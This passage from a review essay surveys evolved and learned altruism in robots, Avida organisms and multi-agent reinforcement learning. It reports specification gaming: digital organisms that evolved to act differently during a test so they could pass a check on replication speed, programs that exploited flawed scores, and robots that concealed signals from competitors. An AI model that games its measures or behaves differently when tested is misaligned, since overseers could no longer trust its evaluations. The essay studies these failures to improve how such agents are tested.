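André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots an extra input showing how often their partner had helped them. Partners stayed together, which seemed to favor direct reciprocity, but it did not evolve in any of ten runs of 2,000 generations. The robots' network could support reciprocity, since André and Nolfi bred efficient reciprocators by rewarding conditional help directly. When they added about one of these reciprocators per generation to an evolving population, reciprocity lasted in all 15 runs.

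Reciprocity was hard to reach by mutation. Every efficient reciprocator bred for comparison differed from a selfish robot in at least 15 of its 182 connections. Robots with only some of these changes did worse than selfish ones. Some followed their partner so closely that they failed to eat, and others ran into it and could not get away. Reciprocity is an advantage only once enough others reciprocate, so there was no selection pressure to refine these clumsy first attempts.

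This weakens some of the more hopeful results from repeated games. Nowak's populations recovered quickly from periods of defection because mutation kept producing new reciprocators. If a reciprocator is 15 mutations away, new ones stop appearing.

André and Nolfi also bred robots that helped unconditionally, then let them evolve among unrelated partners. Helping fell rapidly, as Hamilton's rule predicts, and conditional helping did not evolve in time to stop the decline.

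Helping can last longer if mutation cannot easily remove it. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment in which digital organisms evolved to secrete a substance that benefited their neighbours. The researchers then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations soon lost the secretion genes, but some kept them every time the researchers repeated this stage. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes needed for metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion was likely to do serious damage as well. Such a population would pass a test of persistence because of how its genome happened to be arranged, even though each member would do better if it could stop helping and keep its metabolism intact.

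### Testing Hamilton's rule

Biologists can rarely measure the costs and benefits of helping in animals well enough to test Hamilton's rule precisely, but in a simulation the experimenter can set them. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) put groups of eight simulated robots in an arena with eight food items, which the robots had to find and push to a white wall. Each robot had a neural network with 33 connections, each encoded by one gene. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or shared it.

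A robot that kept an item gained c points. If it shared the item, it gained nothing and the other seven robots split b points equally. With c = 1 and b = 4, for example, each of the seven received 4/7 of a point. Robots left offspring in proportion to their points.

Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by cloning. A group of eight clones has a relatedness of 1, and eight robots picked at random have a relatedness of about 0. Seven clones and one outsider give 0.75, because a robot picked at random has a 7/8 chance of being a clone, and 6/7 of a clone's companions are identical to it. Other mixtures gave about 0.5 and 0.25. They combined these five levels with five ratios of cost to benefit, from 0.01 to 1. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations of 200 groups each for 500 generations.

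At the start, robots shared about half of the few items they collected. In every case, sharing rose to a high level where r was greater than c/b and fell close to zero where r was smaller. Where the two were equal, average sharing stayed near one half, but populations with the same settings ended up with very different levels. Their standardised variance was more than ten times as high as in the other conditions, which is what neutral drift would produce if sharing and keeping were equally successful. The levels of relatedness tested were about 0.25 apart, so the change from low to high sharing locates the threshold only roughly, but the drift where r equalled c/b suggests that Hamilton's rule puts it in the right place.

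The robots violated some assumptions behind simple derivations of Hamilton's rule, such as that mutations have small, independent effects. In two conditions that Waibel and colleagues examined, more than 40% of medium-sized mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter, and the effect of one mutation often depended on another. The rule's predictions were still correct. However, the program guaranteed another assumption, that benefits add up, by making each shared item worth the same however many others the group shared. In nature, benefits often don't add up this way.

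Sharing was also a single output of the network, so it was nearly as ready-made as a move in a game. An earlier experiment, described in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, made helping part of the physical task. Ten robots could push small tokens alone, for one point each, or push large ones together, which gave every robot in the group a point. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related ones worked together on the large ones even though this lowered their own scores.

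The match with Hamilton's rule also depends on how the program turns points into offspring. Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013), in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, compared common ways of doing this in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They derived these conditions, in which r is again relatedness:

| How the program chooses parents | Helpers spread among defectors if | Defectors spread among helpers if |
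|---|---|---|
| In proportion to points | r > c/b | r < c/b |
| In proportion to rank | r > 1/2 | r < 1/2 |
| The best of two picked at random | r > 1/2 | r < 1/2 |
| The best of five picked at random | r > 1/5 | r < 4/5 |
| Equally from the top 20% | r > 1/5 | r < 4/5 |

The amount of good that help does affects selection only under the first method. Suppose one helper appears among defectors and the program copies the better of two agents. The helper beats a defector if it has met another helper, which happens with probability r, and otherwise loses. Winning by a larger margin brings no more offspring. With b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.4, helping spreads under the first method and dies out under the second and third. Under those two methods, helpers and defectors coexist over a wide range of relatedness.

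The costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule are numbers of offspring, and these methods change how points relate to offspring, so the rule itself is not wrong here. But a designer who keeps only the best-scoring agents could not use c/b in points to predict whether altruism will evolve.

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) did not use points. Up to 2,500 agents lived in a grid world where plants grew. Agents died if they ran out of energy and could reproduce if they had enough. An agent could also give a plant's worth of energy to a neighbour. This never helped the giver to survive or reproduce, and the recipient gained only as much energy as the giver lost. Giving could still favour a parent's genes if the energy made more difference to its struggling infant than to the parent.

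Parents evolved to feed their young, and they fed them more when infants found it harder to survive alone. However, the estimated benefit to infants accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of feeding. This relationship weakened when agents could no longer recognise their own offspring, and weakened considerably more when newborns appeared at random places instead of beside their parents. Much of the apparent care for offspring therefore depended on the child being the one nearby.

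### Aiming help and faking the marker

Clones in Waibel and colleagues' experiment could not choose whom to help. Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010), in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, let digital organisms evolve different ways of choosing. They used Avida, a system in which each organism is a program that copies itself, and faster programs leave more copies. The programs in this study were 100 instructions long and lived on a grid of 3,600 cells. Clune and colleagues added instructions for giving energy to a neighbour. Each gift lowered the donor's energy by 5 units and raised the recipient's by 50, and an organism could make up to 100 gifts. They ran each experiment 50 times.

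In experiments by Clune and colleagues, digital organisms could at first give only at random or to a parent or offspring. They evolved to make nearly 100 gifts to these relatives, and selection worked against random giving. The researchers then added an instruction for giving to any neighbour whose program was at least 85% the same. The organisms used this instruction about 90 times each and the one for relatives fewer than ten times. Similarity was the better guide because offspring do not always inherit the altruistic instructions, and over a third of gifts to relatives had gone to organisms that were less than 85% the same.

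In principle, altruists could choose whom to help even better by recognising the altruism gene itself. Biologists call a gene that makes this possible a greenbeard. According to *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects*, such a gene, or a tightly linked set of genes, must make its bearer altruistic, give it a visible marker such as a green beard, and make it respond to that marker in others. A mutant that keeps the marker but stops helping still receives help. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* argues that these "falsebeards" should make greenbeard altruism short-lived.

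Clune and colleagues tried to exclude falsebeards, organisms that carry the marker for altruism but don't give. Their greenbeard instruction gave only to organisms that carried the same instruction and had used it at least once. It still lost to giving based on similarity, because an organism that gave once received as much as one that gave fifty times, while using less energy. When Clune and colleagues raised the number of gifts needed to qualify to 25, 50 and 100, the organisms gave about that many times and hardly any more. Greenbeard giving beat the other methods once the requirement reached 100.

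Families are better protected against such cheats. A mutant that gives less can exploit its parents and offspring, but more distant organisms do not treat it as kin. Once its descendants have replaced the generous relatives, they can receive only from one another, and more generous families can displace them. *Suicidal selection*, a study of self-sacrifice in Avida, explains that cheats can still benefit if too many organisms count as kin, while altruists with other useful mutations may fail to spread if too few do.

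Clune and colleagues eventually got a marker to work without a fixed threshold. Organisms gave only to others that gave exactly as often as they did. Giving rose nearly to the maximum and stayed there for thousands of generations. Donors and recipients were on average about 53 edits apart, compared with 14 for kin giving, so this altruism extended well beyond close relatives.

Altruism among Clune and colleagues' digital organisms depended on a marker that always showed its bearer's generosity accurately, because the program measured the giving and displayed the result. Hammond and Axelrod's markers on a grid, by contrast, were independent of the rules for helping. Clune and colleagues doubt that natural organisms use anything as elaborate as matching beard colours, but simpler greenbeards do exist. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* describes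 one in a social amoeba. Mutants without a working copy of the gene cheat in mixed populations, but they produce few spores when they develop only among themselves, so they probably die out.

### Keeping information from competitors

Information can be help too, and withholding it can be hard to see. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated groups of ten unrelated robots in an arena with food and poison. Both sources gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained points for time near food and lost points for time near poison. Each robot could also emit blue light that the others could see. Emitting light took no energy, but attracting others to the food was a disadvantage because only eight robots could fit around it.

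Mitri and colleagues evolved 20 populations of 100 groups of robots for 500 generations. At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so blue light became concentrated there and robots evolved to follow it. The information the light carried about the food's location peaked at generation 16. Robots then evolved to emit less light near food, and by the last ten generations 61.5% never emitted any there. This didn't require a concept of secrecy, because robots that attracted fewer competitors scored higher and left more offspring.

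The robots' light never became completely uninformative. As it became a poorer guide to food, other robots followed it less, so emitting light did less harm to the emitter and selection against it weakened. At the end, 11% of robots still emitted light more than half the time they were near food. These robots were variants that selection had not yet removed, though an observer who saw only them might have thought them generous.

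In related experiments that Lehman and colleagues describe, robots evolved to signal the location of food under conditions expected to favour altruism. Under competition, some evolved to signal at the poison after others had learned to associate blue light with food. Others lit up at the food but stayed behind it, where their competitors could not see the light. A researcher who measured honesty by how often robots lit up near food would have rated these last robots as highly honest.

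### High scores without the intended behaviour

Selection often produces something that scores well without doing what the score was meant to reward. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 surprising results from researchers, including many in which evolving programs exploited flaws in a simulator or a scoring rule. When Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving fast, they evolved tall bodies and fell over. In water, some twitched small body parts to exploit errors in the physics calculation that gave them free energy. In another project, programs scored well if their output matched a set of stored files. One program deleted the files, which gave it and the others perfect scores.

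In the case most relevant to tests of altruism, digital organisms evolved to behave differently when tested. Charles Ofria, who later co-authored the Avida study of greenbeards, wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. His system measured each mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Speeds still began to rise, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

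Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment. The organisms evolved so that they randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped up replication. Some therefore passed the test by luck and replicated faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by comparing organisms' replication in the normal environment with that of their ancestors.

Cannell's plan depends on agents not knowing that they are in a simulation. Ofria's organisms had no beliefs at all, but they still evolved to behave differently during the test, because they could detect a difference between the test and the rest of their lives, and selection removed those that failed. Keeping agents ignorant of computers would not by itself prevent them from evolving the same way.

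A measure of helpfulness can have the same problem because it records a few events that usually accompany help. Waibel and colleagues measured altruism as the share of collected food that robots gave away. By that measure, a robot that collects one item and shares it is perfectly altruistic, while one that collects ten and shares six scores only 60%, although it gives the group six times as much. This did not distort their experiment, because selection acted on points, not the measure. A designer who bred robots for the measure itself could get robots that hardly forage. If a program rewarded robots for rescuing stuck partners, and collisions could make a partner stuck, robots might evolve to ram their partners first.

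Lehman and colleagues chose striking cases from 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how often such failures occur. They advise researchers to watch what the agents do and to look for ways the agents could exploit the set-up. Human judges could catch the ramming robots, but would have more trouble catching behaviour that appears only outside the test.

### Moving evolved signals to another world

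Waibel and colleagues report that their group had earlier put evolved networks into real robots, and that the robots behaved much as they had in a detailed physical simulation. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics*, tried a larger change. Two robots had evolved together in a flat, simplified world, where they searched for food and could signal to each other. Montes-Gonzalez moved their networks, without retraining, into a three-dimensional simulation with friction, inertia and collisions. The robots succeeded if both got within 8 cm of the food.

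After some corrections to how the networks' outputs drove the wheels and to one of the receiver's inputs, Montes-Gonzalez ran 30 trials from different starting positions. The robot that mainly served as the sender reached the food only once, though its recorded proximity scores imply that it came within 9 cm in seven other trials. The receiver never reached the food, and its average score corresponds to a closest approach of about 67 cm in an arena 1.5 metres wide.

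Montes-Gonzalez then asked whether the receiver failed because the signal had no direction. In a second set of trials, the receiver's input for the direction of the food gave the sender's direction instead whenever the sender signalled and the receiver was still far from the food. The receiver's closest approach to the food was nearer in seven of the 30 trials, slightly further away in four, and unchanged in the rest. In the two best trials it got to within about 8.5 cm, just short of success.

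So the signal could still influence the receiver, at least in this altered form. Montes-Gonzalez suspects that the receiver could not navigate well enough under the new physics to use the information. Its network also gave more weight to avoiding obstacles, relative to approaching food, than the sender's did. But the study covers only one pair of networks and has no detailed record of when the robots signalled. It also gives no success rate for the original flat world, so it cannot show how much of the failure the move caused.

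The result is very weak evidence about motives. The move left the networks' connections unchanged, so any disposition to help was still there and only its effects had changed. A robot that cared about its partner could fail in the same way if it could not steer. Success would have been equally ambiguous, because a fixed habit of signalling near food would still be useful in any world where the partner could follow the signal. It would be more informative to move the food away from where the sender usually signals, or put poison there, and check whether the sender changes its signals to suit what now benefits the receiver. Even then, the sender could pass by following a rule such as "signal at food, stay dark at poison".

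## Reinforcement learning agents in shared worlds

In reinforcement learning, an agent's network changes as it acts and collects rewards, whereas an evolved robot keeps the same network all its life and only its descendants can behave differently. When several agents learn in the same world, each one is part of the world the others are learning about.

### Learning beside other learners

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied this situation with deep Q-networks, which are Q-learners like those of Meylahn and Schäfer with a neural network to make the estimates. After acting, the agent adjusts its estimate Q of the long-term value of the action a in the situation s:

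Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, γ is the weight on future rewards, and α sets the size of the adjustment.

This rule doesn't refer to other agents, so an independent learner treats them as part of a changing environment. Suppose two such learners play single rounds of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and each currently helps 60% of the time. Refusing earns 1.8 on average and helping earns 0.8, so both learn to refuse more. Once both nearly always refuse, refusing earns about 0 and helping about −1. Both are worse off than when they started, even though refusing earned 1 more on average than helping at every stage. Neither learner could connect its own refusals with the other's later ones.

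Remembering earlier rounds can help learners escape mutual defection, but they may not learn to use that information. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, trained two selfish learners that could see both players' previous moves. Helping reduced a learner's own reward by only 0.2 and raised its partner's by 1.2, yet both learners ended up always defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin's mixed populations show that selfish learners can do better under other settings, so defection is common but not inevitable among independent learners.

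### Scarcity, patience and larger networks

In richer worlds, an agent has to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as whether to. Leibo and colleagues built two such worlds. In one, Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and an apple grows back some time after an agent takes it. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. The shooter gets no direct reward for this but has all the apples to itself while the other agent is gone.

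After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and much less where apples were plentiful. These differences appeared early and mostly persisted, and any changes in the rate of firing with further training were nearly always increases. Peaceful behavior in a rich world may therefore be weak evidence of how agents trained with the same algorithm would behave in a poor one. This is close to McCluskey's worry about simulated worlds with different resources.

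In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey. When one catches it, every wolf nearby receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Some pairs learned to meet first and hunt together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that the extra capacity helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. When the researchers matched trained cooperators and defectors against one another, both games could produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the opposite effects could not have been predicted from the payoffs alone.

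Agents that gave more weight to the future defected more in both games. Under the folk theorem, patience makes cooperation possible among players who can anticipate retaliation. A patient independent learner in Gathering can instead value the apples it will collect once its rival is gone.

### Rewarding agents for what others get

The most direct remedy is to add other agents' rewards to the agent's own. In the simplest version, each of N agents learns from the group's average reward:

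r<sub>i</sub>′ = (r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>N</sub>)/N

Researchers often test learned altruism in a game called Cleanup. Agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no reward. Agents trained only on their own rewards rarely clean, and they end up with almost no apples. If five agents instead split all rewards equally, an agent gains 1/5 from eating an apple and 2/5 from cleaning that lets others eat two more.

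Kong and colleagues put one agent trained on the group's reward in a game with three selfish learners. It did all the cleaning and got no apples, while the other three ate. Over the whole game, this is altruism if measured in apples, but the agent was acting in its own interest under its training reward, because the designer had counted the others' apples as its own. Anyone reporting altruism in a learning agent therefore has to state which reward the helper gave up.

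Sharing rewards also makes learning harder. Much of an agent's reward comes from other agents' actions, so it may be rewarded while standing still and learn to stand still. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) notes that it gets worse as the number of agents increases.

Hughes and colleagues instead penalised unequal outcomes, using a formula that economists had developed to explain people's choices in laboratory games:

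u<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e<sub>j</sub> − e<sub>i</sub>, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>j</sub>, 0)

In this formula, e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards in which older rewards count for less, and the sums run over the other agents. The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, and the β term penalises it for having more. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In a group of five, if one agent has a running total of 8 and the other four have nothing, the β term subtracts 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 from that agent's reward at that step, and the penalty continues until the gap closes.

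In Cleanup, when five guilty agents played together, two of them ended up doing most of the cleaning. The penalty works because cleaning grows apples for the others, which is the quickest way to close the gap. The benefit disappeared when the penalty arrived late, so part of the penalty's effect was to give agents an immediate signal about harm that would otherwise show up much later.

Envy helped in Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave some unpicked, but not in Cleanup. Agents in both games can fine one another. A fine takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent that imposes it. In Harvest, one envious agent in a group of five fined the others often enough to keep the apples growing, though the group lost a great deal to fines.

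Hughes and colleagues also tried the two penalties in games where two agents were in separate rooms. In one game, an agent that held all the apples could press a button to send the rest to the other room. Guilty agents pressed it, although this could only reduce their own supply. In another game, an agent could destroy a richer neighbour's apples without gaining any, and envious agents did so. A dislike of inequality can produce both gifts and spite, so it is a risky substitute for concern about others' welfare.

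### Letting selection write the reward

In the methods above, the designer decides how much others' rewards count. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, left that decision to selection. Each agent learned from its apples plus an inner reward:

r<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub><sup>E</sup> + v<sup>T</sup>σ(W<sup>T</sup>f<sub>i</sub> + b)

The first term is the ordinary reward from the game. The second is the output of a small network with two hidden units. Its input, f<sub>i</sub>, lists every player's recent rewards, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. In the more successful version, a reward lost half its weight in this list after about 27 steps. The evolving values W, v and b determine whether other players' success increases the agent's reward, decreases it or has no effect.

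Fifty agents learned in randomly drawn groups of five while their inner rewards evolved. When each agent had its own inner reward and selection favoured those that ate the most apples, the agents did no better in the game Cleanup than agents without one. Theory predicts this because an inner reward that makes an agent clean benefits its competitors.

Wang and colleagues found two ways around this. One was assortment, the condition behind Hamilton's rule. They ranked agents by how much each had recently cleaned and grouped those of similar rank. Groups of cleaners did very well, but sorting did not help agents that had no inner reward.

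The other way kept the random groups but gave all five players the same inner reward for each game. Selection of the inner reward depended on the group's total apples, while selection of the rest of an agent still depended on the apples it collected itself. This worked as well as sorting, and as well as the hand-written penalties of Hughes and colleagues. The inner reward that evolved for Cleanup was simple and mostly rewarded an agent when other agents received rewards, but Harvest needed a more complicated one.

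Wang and colleagues liken the shared version to group selection. It also fits Hamilton's rule, though this is an inference. All five players carry the same inner reward, so relatedness within the group is 1 for this component, and any sacrifice that raises the group's total helps the inner reward spread. Selection produced the altruism, but the designers made selection act on the group's total and gave every agent perfect knowledge of the others' rewards.

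### Changing what a partner learns

Agents can also come to cooperate without any reward for helping. An ordinary learner asks which change in its own play would pay if its partner stayed as it is. A learner that shapes its partner also counts how the partner will adapt. If V<sub>i</sub> is agent i's expected reward and θ<sub>i</sub> and θ<sub>j</sub> are the settings of the two networks, it tries to increase

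V<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub>, θ<sub>j</sub> + Δθ<sub>j</sub>)

where Δθ<sub>j</sub> is the partner's next learning step, which depends on θ<sub>i</sub>. Kong and colleagues tested a well-known algorithm of this type, LOLA, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and it reached a high joint reward where independent learners had defected.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents can pick up this ability without a special formula. They trained sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game, against many different kinds of partner. The models learned to work out during a game how best to respond to each partner. This made them easy to extort, for the same reason that a selfish learner gives in to the extortioners described earlier. When two such agents each tried to push the other into helping,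 the mutual pressure led them to cooperate. Each agent cooperated because doing so served its own reward, so the result gives no reason to expect agents to help a partner that cannot push back.

Kong and colleagues' own algorithm, LASE, pays partners for being useful. Each agent hands over a share of every reward it receives, and what it gives is what it loses. Agent i's share for agent j is

w<sub>ij</sub> = (Q − Q̄)/[(N − 1)(Q<sub>max</sub> − Q<sub>min</sub>)]

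where Q is the future reward that i expects given what j has just done, and Q̄ is the average over everything j might have done, weighted by how likely i thought each action was. Q<sub>max</sub> and Q<sub>min</sub> are the values for j's best and worst options from i's point of view. Negative shares become zero. Agent i then learns from the reward it keeps plus the gifts it receives.

Suppose that in a group of four, agent i expects 10 if j cleans and 4 if it does not, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is 7, so when j cleans, j's share is (10 − 7)/(3 × 6), or one sixth. The share is larger when i expected the help less, reaching one third if i had been certain that j would not clean. It falls to zero if i had been certain that j would, so a perfectly reliable helper gets nothing.

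This may explain why two LASE agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma settled at cooperating about 93% of the time. As an agent becomes more predictable, the gifts it receives shrink, until defecting again gives it slightly more reward than cooperating.

In Cleanup, one of four LASE agents did all the cleaning and ate no apples, but it received the largest gifts. On a scale where 1 is perfect equality, rewards after gifts scored 0.80, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total reward. LASE agents therefore resemble employers more than altruists, because the reward they give away at each step keeps another agent cleaning the river they depend on.

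### Taking the added reward away

The effect of removing an added reward depends on whether the developers also stop the learning. If they do, the network no longer changes and the agent goes on acting as it did, since it needs rewards to learn but not to act. Developers do this routinely. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a test suite discussed below, recommends switching off an extra reward used to teach agents to cook before testing them. But Hughes and colleagues' agents could see everyone's recent rewards, and Wang and colleagues' agents received their own last inner reward as an input. Cutting off these inputs might change how an agent acts even after its network has stopped learning.

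If an agent keeps learning from its own reward alone, most of its altruism should disappear. Hughes and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Kong and colleagues do not report trying this, so the last column below is a prediction based on how the agents learn.

| Method | Who writes the altruism in | After further learning on the agent's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The designer | Cleaning earns the cleaner too little and fades |
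| Penalty for inequality | The designer, who also sets its size | Cleaning fades, and fining stops where it brings the agent no gain |
| Evolved inner reward | Selection, by a criterion the designer chose | As with a shared reward |
| Shaping the partner | Nobody, as agents pursue their own reward | There is nothing to remove, and cooperation lasts while partners respond |
| LASE | The designer, through the rule for gifts | Without gifts, the cleaner is unpaid and stops |

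The prediction could fail where cooperation has become self-supporting, because agents that learned to reciprocate under a shared reward might keep doing so for selfish reasons. A lone cleaner has no such reason if the other agents ignore what it does.

How this applies to Cannell's plan depends on whether the released system keeps learning, and from what. If it kept adapting to its own success, it would be in the situation the last column describes.

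### Partners the agent has never met

Success in training shows that an algorithm can produce agents that help their training partners when the reward favours helping. Only a test with held-out partners can show whether they also help agents they did not train with.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 small worlds for two to sixteen players, with about 85 tests. Developers may train their agents in a world for as long as they like. For the test, these agents, called the focal group, stop learning and enter the same world with background agents they have never met.

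The researchers trained the background agents separately, often with special rewards that led them to behave in a particular way. In Clean Up, Melting Pot's version of the river game, one kind of background agent cleans only while others are cleaning. In some tests, the focal agents are in the majority and must cope with a few unfamiliar background agents, while in others they are in the minority and must adapt to how the background agents behave. In a third kind of test, every player is a copy of one focal agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

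Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a version trained on the group's average reward. They trained each agent for a billion steps, then scored agents by the average reward of the focal group, on a scale that usually ran from the score of an agent acting at random to the score of one trained directly on the test.

Overall, agents trained on the shared reward did worse than selfish ones. In a stag hunt, where hunting the big prize is rewarded only if others join in, two of the three algorithms scored similarly in training with either reward. But when they played with strangers, the shared-reward versions fell much closer to random play, because they had practised only with cooperative partners and defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only shared-reward agents learned to do significantly better than random.

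These scores count only the focal agents' own rewards, so a generous agent loses points when a stranger takes advantage of it. Leibo and colleagues also measured the background agents' rewards in tests where focal agents did not outnumber them. On average, background agents earned more with shared-reward focal agents than with selfish ones. The exceptions were mainly the chemistry and cooking worlds, where the shared-reward agents had not learned the task. Helping thus carried over to unfamiliar partners, even though learning was switched off and rewards were not shared during the test. The agents lacked resistance to exploiters, and a single cooperation score would not have distinguished that weakness from a failure to help.

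### Copies, kin and private conventions

Developers often train an agent against copies of itself, because copies are easy to make and always equally skilled. Relatedness between copies is 1, as for the identical programs discussed under Hamilton's rule. If developers then keep the network with the best score, a network that helps in the donation game wins whenever b > c. This comparison with kinship is an inference that Leibo and colleagues do not make, but it suggests that such helpfulness can be fragile because the network has helped only copies of itself in training and meets unrelated agents after release.

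The comparison holds for selection between networks, but not for every kind of learning. When one network plays both sides and learns from each side's own reward, refusing still earns c more reward, because each update treats the other side's move as fixed. A shared reward removes this advantage because a partner's gain counts as much as the agent's own.

Agents that always train together also settle on habits that outsiders cannot know. In one Melting Pot world, two players who meet earn a reward only if they have chosen the same colour, and no colour is better than another. One population may settle on red and another on blue. Each then cooperates perfectly among its own members, but a red player and a blue player earn nothing when they meet. With three colours, two populations trained separately would match only a third of the time. An agent can therefore fail with a stranger because it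 doesn't know the stranger's convention, even if it is willing to help.

Fixed roles cause a similar problem. Suppose a group of five contains two agents that always clean and three that always eat, and no apples grow without a cleaner. If a tester fills five places by drawing from the group at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of getting no cleaner is about 8%. If the tester fills all five places with copies of one randomly chosen agent, the chance is 60%. Leibo and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a chemistry world, where one algorithm did well in training and with strangers but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent.

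### Exploiters and larger groups

Several of the studies above give indirect evidence about exploiters. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", because cooperation in Cleanup needed a group made up largely of guilty agents. Kong and colleagues placed a LASE agent with one agent that always cleaned, one that always went for apples and one that moved at random. The LASE agent gave much more to the cleaner than to the apple-eater. When it was placed with three selfish learners, its gifts led one of them to clean, and the group earned about as much as when the agent trained on the group's reward did all the cleaning itself.

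The LASE agent defends itself by withholding gifts from an agent that never cleans, but it learned alongside the selfish agents for 30,000 episodes. This shows that it can adapt to selfish partners when it has time. It does not show that an agent that has finished training would resist an exploiter trained to find its weaknesses. Because the gift formula rewards unexpected help, such an exploiter might receive more by seeming unreliable and helping occasionally.

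The evidence on group size has a similar gap. Kong and colleagues report that LASE also works with eight agents on a larger map, but this does not show whether a trained agent keeps helping when its group grows. Melting Pot comes closer to testing this by varying how many players come from the focal group while keeping the size of the world fixed. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Melting Pot Contest* that behaviour that works for a few agents often fails when many adopt it. For example, one agent may take too much from a shared stock without doing harm, but a whole group doing so can destroy it.

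### The contest and later results

Trivedi and colleagues ran a public contest in 2023 with four Melting Pot worlds for seven to sixteen players. The final round had 51 held-out tests, and 8 of the 23 teams beat the best earlier algorithm. The winner relied on rules its programmers wrote by hand for each world, including ways to tell fellow team members from background agents, and used no learning.

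High-scoring teams often left the background agents badly off. In one recorded game, two focal agents eliminated the only outsider and then divided the territory peacefully. This behaviour scored well because the contest counted only the focal group's rewards. A researcher who looked only at how teammates treated each other would have called the focal agents cooperative. The Southampton team in the anniversary tournament and the own-group helpers on Hammond and Axelrod's grid showed the same pattern.

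Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to estimate how well each entry did on tests that called for particular skills, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following conventions, and on tests that called for none of them. The top entries stood out most on tests that called for none of these skills, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions. The estimates are rough because few tests called for some of the skills, but they support the suspicion that the leading teams had won largely by means other than these skills.

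Trivedi and colleagues concluded that Melting Pot "remains an unsolved problem". The contest still appears to be the broadest published comparison with held-out partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the successor that the contest's organisers planned for language models.

Newer learning methods have been tested on smaller parts of the suite. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six of its worlds, including Clean Up and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and holds part of the set back for testing. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) presents agents that infer what an unfamiliar partner is about to do when they can see only part of the world. These agents had the best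 average results in two other games and one Melting Pot world, and the evaluation also included people. One of the two games is a version of Overcooked, in which the players share the reward for each dish. An agent that scores well there can work with a stranger, but it never has to give anything up to help.

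## Societies of language models given their characters by prompt

Most of the reinforcement learning agents described so far began with an untrained network and learned from the rewards in their world. Before a simulation starts, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and from further training by its developer. The researcher turns it into an agent with a prompt, a text that describes the world, the possible actions and often a character to play. In each round, the program adds recent events to the prompt and asks the model what the agent does next. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same throughout.

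Only the text in the agents' prompts changes during such a simulation, while the model's weights stay fixed. An agent can repay a favour because its prompt contains a record of the favour, and it can follow a new norm because it has read the norm. If the researcher deletes the record, the agent returns to its original behaviour. The simulation can reveal dispositions that the model already has, or how well it plays a part, but it does not make the model more altruistic, because that would take further training.

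### Sharing a lake

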